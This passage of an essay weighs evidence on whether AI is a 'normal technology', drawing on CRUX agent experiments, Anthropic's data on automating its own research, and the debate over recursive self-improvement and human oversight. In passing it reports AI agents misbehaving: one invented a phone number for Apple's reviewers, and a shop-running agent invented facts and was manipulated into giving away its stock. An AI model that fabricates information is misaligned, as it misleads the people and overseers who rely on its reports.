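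Narayanan never named the index as a sign, but its rise weakens his and Kapoor's objection that test scores reveal little about usefulness. This test consists of useful work, and AI's success rate on it rose from near zero to four in ten within 13 months.

Their better reply is that an average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) described two agents that are both 70% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, while the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A business could give the first agent the jobs it does well, but it would have to check everything the second one did. An index score of 41.3% could describe either kind of agent. Narayanan's team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, for four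 aspects of reliability: consistency, coping with small changes, recognising their own failures, and failing without lasting damage. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan also offered a rule of thumb: for now, an agent can have only two of three properties, which are being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and being trustworthy where mistakes are expensive. An assistant with a credit card is meant to have all three. The hotel booking fits his rule, and a few million unsupervised purchases with hardly any such errors would refute it.

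Progress on the index may soon allow a stronger test of the normal technology view. The odds of success rose from about 1:39 to 7:10, a 27-fold increase. Another increase of that size over the next 13 months would bring the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. If clients then kept hiring freelancers much as before, that would be good evidence that the obstacles lie outside the models, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If clients stopped within a year or two, it would be hard to keep saying that the change takes decades.

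### An app for the App Store

In April 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor joined 15 other researchers in launching CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). It runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task and people study the record of what it did. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so benchmarks can overstate ability. Benchmarks can also understate it, for example when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could otherwise do the job. In an open-world evaluation, a person can clear that obstacle and let the agent continue.

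For the first experiment, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was easier than the other steps, which included signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with reviewers whom the team did not control. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of work and $50 of AI use, and the team did two practice runs that stopped before contacting Apple.

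The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. The run cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app accounted for $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the team had told the agent to do every five minutes.

The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details the team had already given it, which led to the only avoidable human intervention. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, though Apple still approved the app. The finished app has a sound switch that doesn't work. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that agents were extremely close to doing the whole job alone. Four weeks before publishing, they had warned Apple that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

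This bears on Narayanan's sign about a small team that builds a reliable agent without worrying about cost. A small team did get an agent through a real bureaucracy, and fairly cheaply. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails half the time could easily produce the same result. Kapoor and colleagues designed CRUX as an early warning, to find the most that agents can do under good conditions. Narayanan's sign is about how dependably agents do it, so CRUX would have to repeat the same errand many times to establish whether the sign has appeared.

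### Six days to write a research paper

The second published experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was made for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days on each question, $3,000 of AI use and time on specialised chips. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper on it as conference reviewers would.

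They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their AI budget unspent. In about 15 rounds of review, an AI referee never accepted a draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both papers also ran over the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

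Members of the group made forecasts before the experiment, which is rare on this side of the debate. Twelve of them gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the authors, which the agents did. Nine of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering, but most were right to doubt the agents' judgement.

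Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating the work on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software doesn't easily explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledged that their known position on recursive self-improvement could influence the work, and said they wanted "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

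The result contrasts with Claude's advance on the Riemann hypothesis the same month, which came only after a person told it to keep going. The CRUX agents gave up after five hours, and nobody told them that was too soon. The limit may not last long if the agents only needed a simple prompt like that, but it could last much longer if the difference is that a proof is easier to check than a research finding. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which should help distinguish these explanations.

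### Deference inside AI companies

Another of Narayanan's signs is broad deference to AI inside the companies that build it. In September 2026, Anthropic released relevant data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share was zero at Level 5, the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart.

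None of the three measurements covers procurement or money, which were also part of the sign. The best public evidence on those comes from Project Vend, an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues summarise. From June 2025 a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week, although Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, has since given another agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let it hire the staff. These are experiments, and as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic doesn't run its own finances this way.

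### Where each sign stands

| Sign | Evidence by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Skills from games or simulations carry over to open-ended tasks | AI completes far more paid projects, but outsiders don't know what companies trained it on | Too vague to decide |
| A small team builds a reliable shopping or wedding agent | The CRUX agent published an app, in one attempt | Partly met |
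| Someone develops a real-world skill in a lab | No clear example comparable to driving or wedding planning | Not met |
| A general personal assistant works out of the box | Muse and Dots, with serious errors | Partly met |
| A model learns a language from a phrasebook | No well-known demonstration of fluency | Not met |
| Reasoning makes up for poor grasp of context | Agents manage longer errands, for reasons nobody has separated | Too vague to decide |
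| AI companies defer broadly to AI | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research work | Partly met |
| The cyber balance shifts to attackers | AI finds many more security flaws, which both sides can use | Too vague to decide |
| Developers build and deploy strong AGI | Agents still fail at open-ended research | Not met, with nine years left |
| Developers achieve RSI | Anthropic and OpenAI both say it hasn't happened | Not met |
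| AI beats trained humans at forecasting or at persuasion against self-interest | Nobody has fixed which AI tools the humans may use | Too vague to decide |

The first row may never be settled without help from the AI companies. In a 2025 discussion with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that testing whether a skill has carried over requires knowing what the AI trained on. An agent that completes a freelance design project may have generalised from other training data, or its developer may have paid designers to produce thousands of similar projects.

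Cybersecurity has a similar gap. Kapoor and colleagues thought that Anthropic's use of AI to find security flaws could push defenders to adopt AI quickly. The same methods could equally help attackers once similar models spread. The regular contests Narayanan asked for would be the way to find out which side benefits more.

The wider economy has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the employment and pay of radiologists were still rising. But most short-timeline forecasters hadn't expected large economic effects by 2026 either, so this barely favours either view. Thompson saw RSI as the development that could overturn the normal technology view, and cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of it by 2028.

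### Six things that people confuse

Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, responded to Anthropic's chart in late September. He welcomed the company's openness but didn't think the chart implied that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was close. He argued that people who read it that way were treating six different things as one. He didn't define the six, so the middle column below is a plain reading of his terms.

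| Step | Plain meaning | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | A researcher hands AI a job and remains responsible for it | Common at AI companies |
| Automating a task | AI does the job with nobody involved | Zero at Anthropic's Level 5 |
| Automating a process | AI runs a whole project and decides what to do next | Failed in both CRUX research projects |
| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner | About 2x at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
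| RSI | AI designs and builds its own successor | Not yet |
| Intelligence explosion | Each round of RSI makes the next one faster | None |

Narayanan is right that none of these guarantees the next, but they don't have to happen in this order either. By METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably while people were still involved in every kind of research task, so keeping people involved doesn't by itself keep progress slow.

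Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI comes to automate every task in most cognitive jobs. In his view, people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they will keep doing the essential, hard-to-describe work between tasks at human speed. The CRUX agents failed at this sort of work, such as deciding when an idea deserves more time, but he set those failures aside because AI might overcome them soon.

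That concession makes the argument harder to defend, because if AI acquires judgement and creativity, it isn't obvious what would keep it from also doing the work between tasks. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees this as the only fundamental disagreement left, and has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings. This would also avoid part of the speed limit, because the AI could learn from employees' experience instead of its own failures with customers. The suggestion is plausible for work that leaves a visible trace, but less so for a manager's unspoken reasons for cancelling a project.

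### The precedent of software engineering

Narayanan's main evidence is what happened to programmers. In 2025 many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously, customers would build their own programs instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete. AI has since come to write more or less that much of the code at many companies and teams. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. Code quality, maintenance and burnout have become worries. Narayanan thinks we should expect a similar result in AI research by default, though he allows that the precedent doesn't guarantee it.

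In his July keynote he explained why writing code had never been the main constraint. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. Coding and debugging fall in the middle part, which he puts at perhaps a third of the total. If AI made that third instantaneous and left the rest alone, engineers would be

1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5

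times as productive. He thinks the other two parts are arguably growing as the coding shrinks, which would reduce the gain further.

AI research may not follow this pattern. Cotra estimated in November that doubling the pace of progress would require research labour to become four to nine times as productive. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold gain is possible only if AI has taken over at least three quarters of the work. If her estimate is roughly right, AI has already compressed a much larger share of research at Anthropic than the "maybe one-third" that Narayanan guesses it has compressed in software engineering. Her figure is also rough, so measuring how researchers' use of time has changed would help to settle the question.

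Narayanan has a second argument that doesn't depend on what AI can do. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down even as individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. People notice productivity at once but recognise real progress only in retrospect, so a company could speed up the wrong thing. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research. METR's index can't be used to test this argument, because it measures test scores rather than whether the underlying ideas are any good in the long run.

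### "Full RSI" and human control

Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as a good thing. He wrote that people don't need to supervise every task, as long as they can check the whole process at enough points and companies invest in understanding and controlling AI. This oversight could fail under what he calls "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI develops AI without people. He thinks that loop matters more than superintelligence or the amount of computing power in a training run, and that governments could regulate it more easily.

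He was glad that OpenAI had just written that fully autonomous RSI was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says the company has not reached RSI, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

A rule against closing the loop would need to define a closed loop, and Narayanan's keynote shows how hard that is. At one extreme, a company might announce RSI when a model had only suggested many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI would replace the creativity of the worldwide community of AI researchers. Most of the systems companies are likely to build fall between these extremes. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor has said how little human involvement would count as a closed loop, so their RSI sign still has no threshold.

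### Whether the threshold has moved

Much of the record counts against the suspicion that Narayanan moved the threshold by introducing a new distinction to make a striking result harmless. In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already distinguished advances in AI from their spread, and predicted that AI research would be automated gradually. That same month, Narayanan told Cotra that as AI automates some tasks, job definitions shift to what it can't yet do, and that he saw no sudden jump to AI that runs companies. His September argument is recognisably the one he had made in April, long before Anthropic drew its chart.

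In 2025 he spoke of AI automating some tasks, but by September 2026 he was saying that even complete task automation would bring no discontinuity. He says he has predicted this for a while, but it means that far fewer results would now count against him. In July he also said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement. Later in the same talk he largely withdrew that exception by saying that nothing an AI company does in a lab will put everyone out of work.

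The clearest shift concerns AI-run companies. When Cotra described executives who must let AI make every decision, he replied that the world was definitely headed there and that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. In July 2026 he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, and criticised people who treat it as inevitable. The two scenarios aren't identical, since humans remain executives in Cotra's, at least in title. But he now treats an outcome much like the one he predicted as something to prevent, and if governments do prevent it, nobody will learn whether his prediction was right.

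Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. Within weeks, Claude's advance on the Riemann hypothesis provided a stronger possible counterexample. He had presented his views on creativity as hypotheses that needed testing, so the advance gives him a reason to revise them but doesn't mean he broke a promise.

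Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded several points. They accept that AI agents could make some kinds of AI progress much faster, especially where a computer can check the result. Narayanan also agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. They have not changed their position on the timescale or their claim that the main obstacles lie outside the lab.

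Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have said which of their April 2025 signs have appeared. In July Narayanan judged the framework "very consistent with the evidence" so far, but he meant the theory as a whole. The AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario item by item and published the misses. Narayanan and Kapoor could do the same with the 11 signs above, several of which would support their view.

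Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied publicly to METR's November report either. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, read the report sceptically, noting METR's close ties to the industry, the missing evidence and Anthropic's approaching share sale. Salvaggio also described the report as commissioned by Anthropic, although METR took no payment. Narayanan's September note suggests a different answer, that faster progress isn't RSI and that test scores may not reflect real advances. The first point is sound, but the second would be more useful if he said what measure of AI progress he would accept instead. He and Kapoor could do so in their book on the framework, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said they planned to finish in late 2026.
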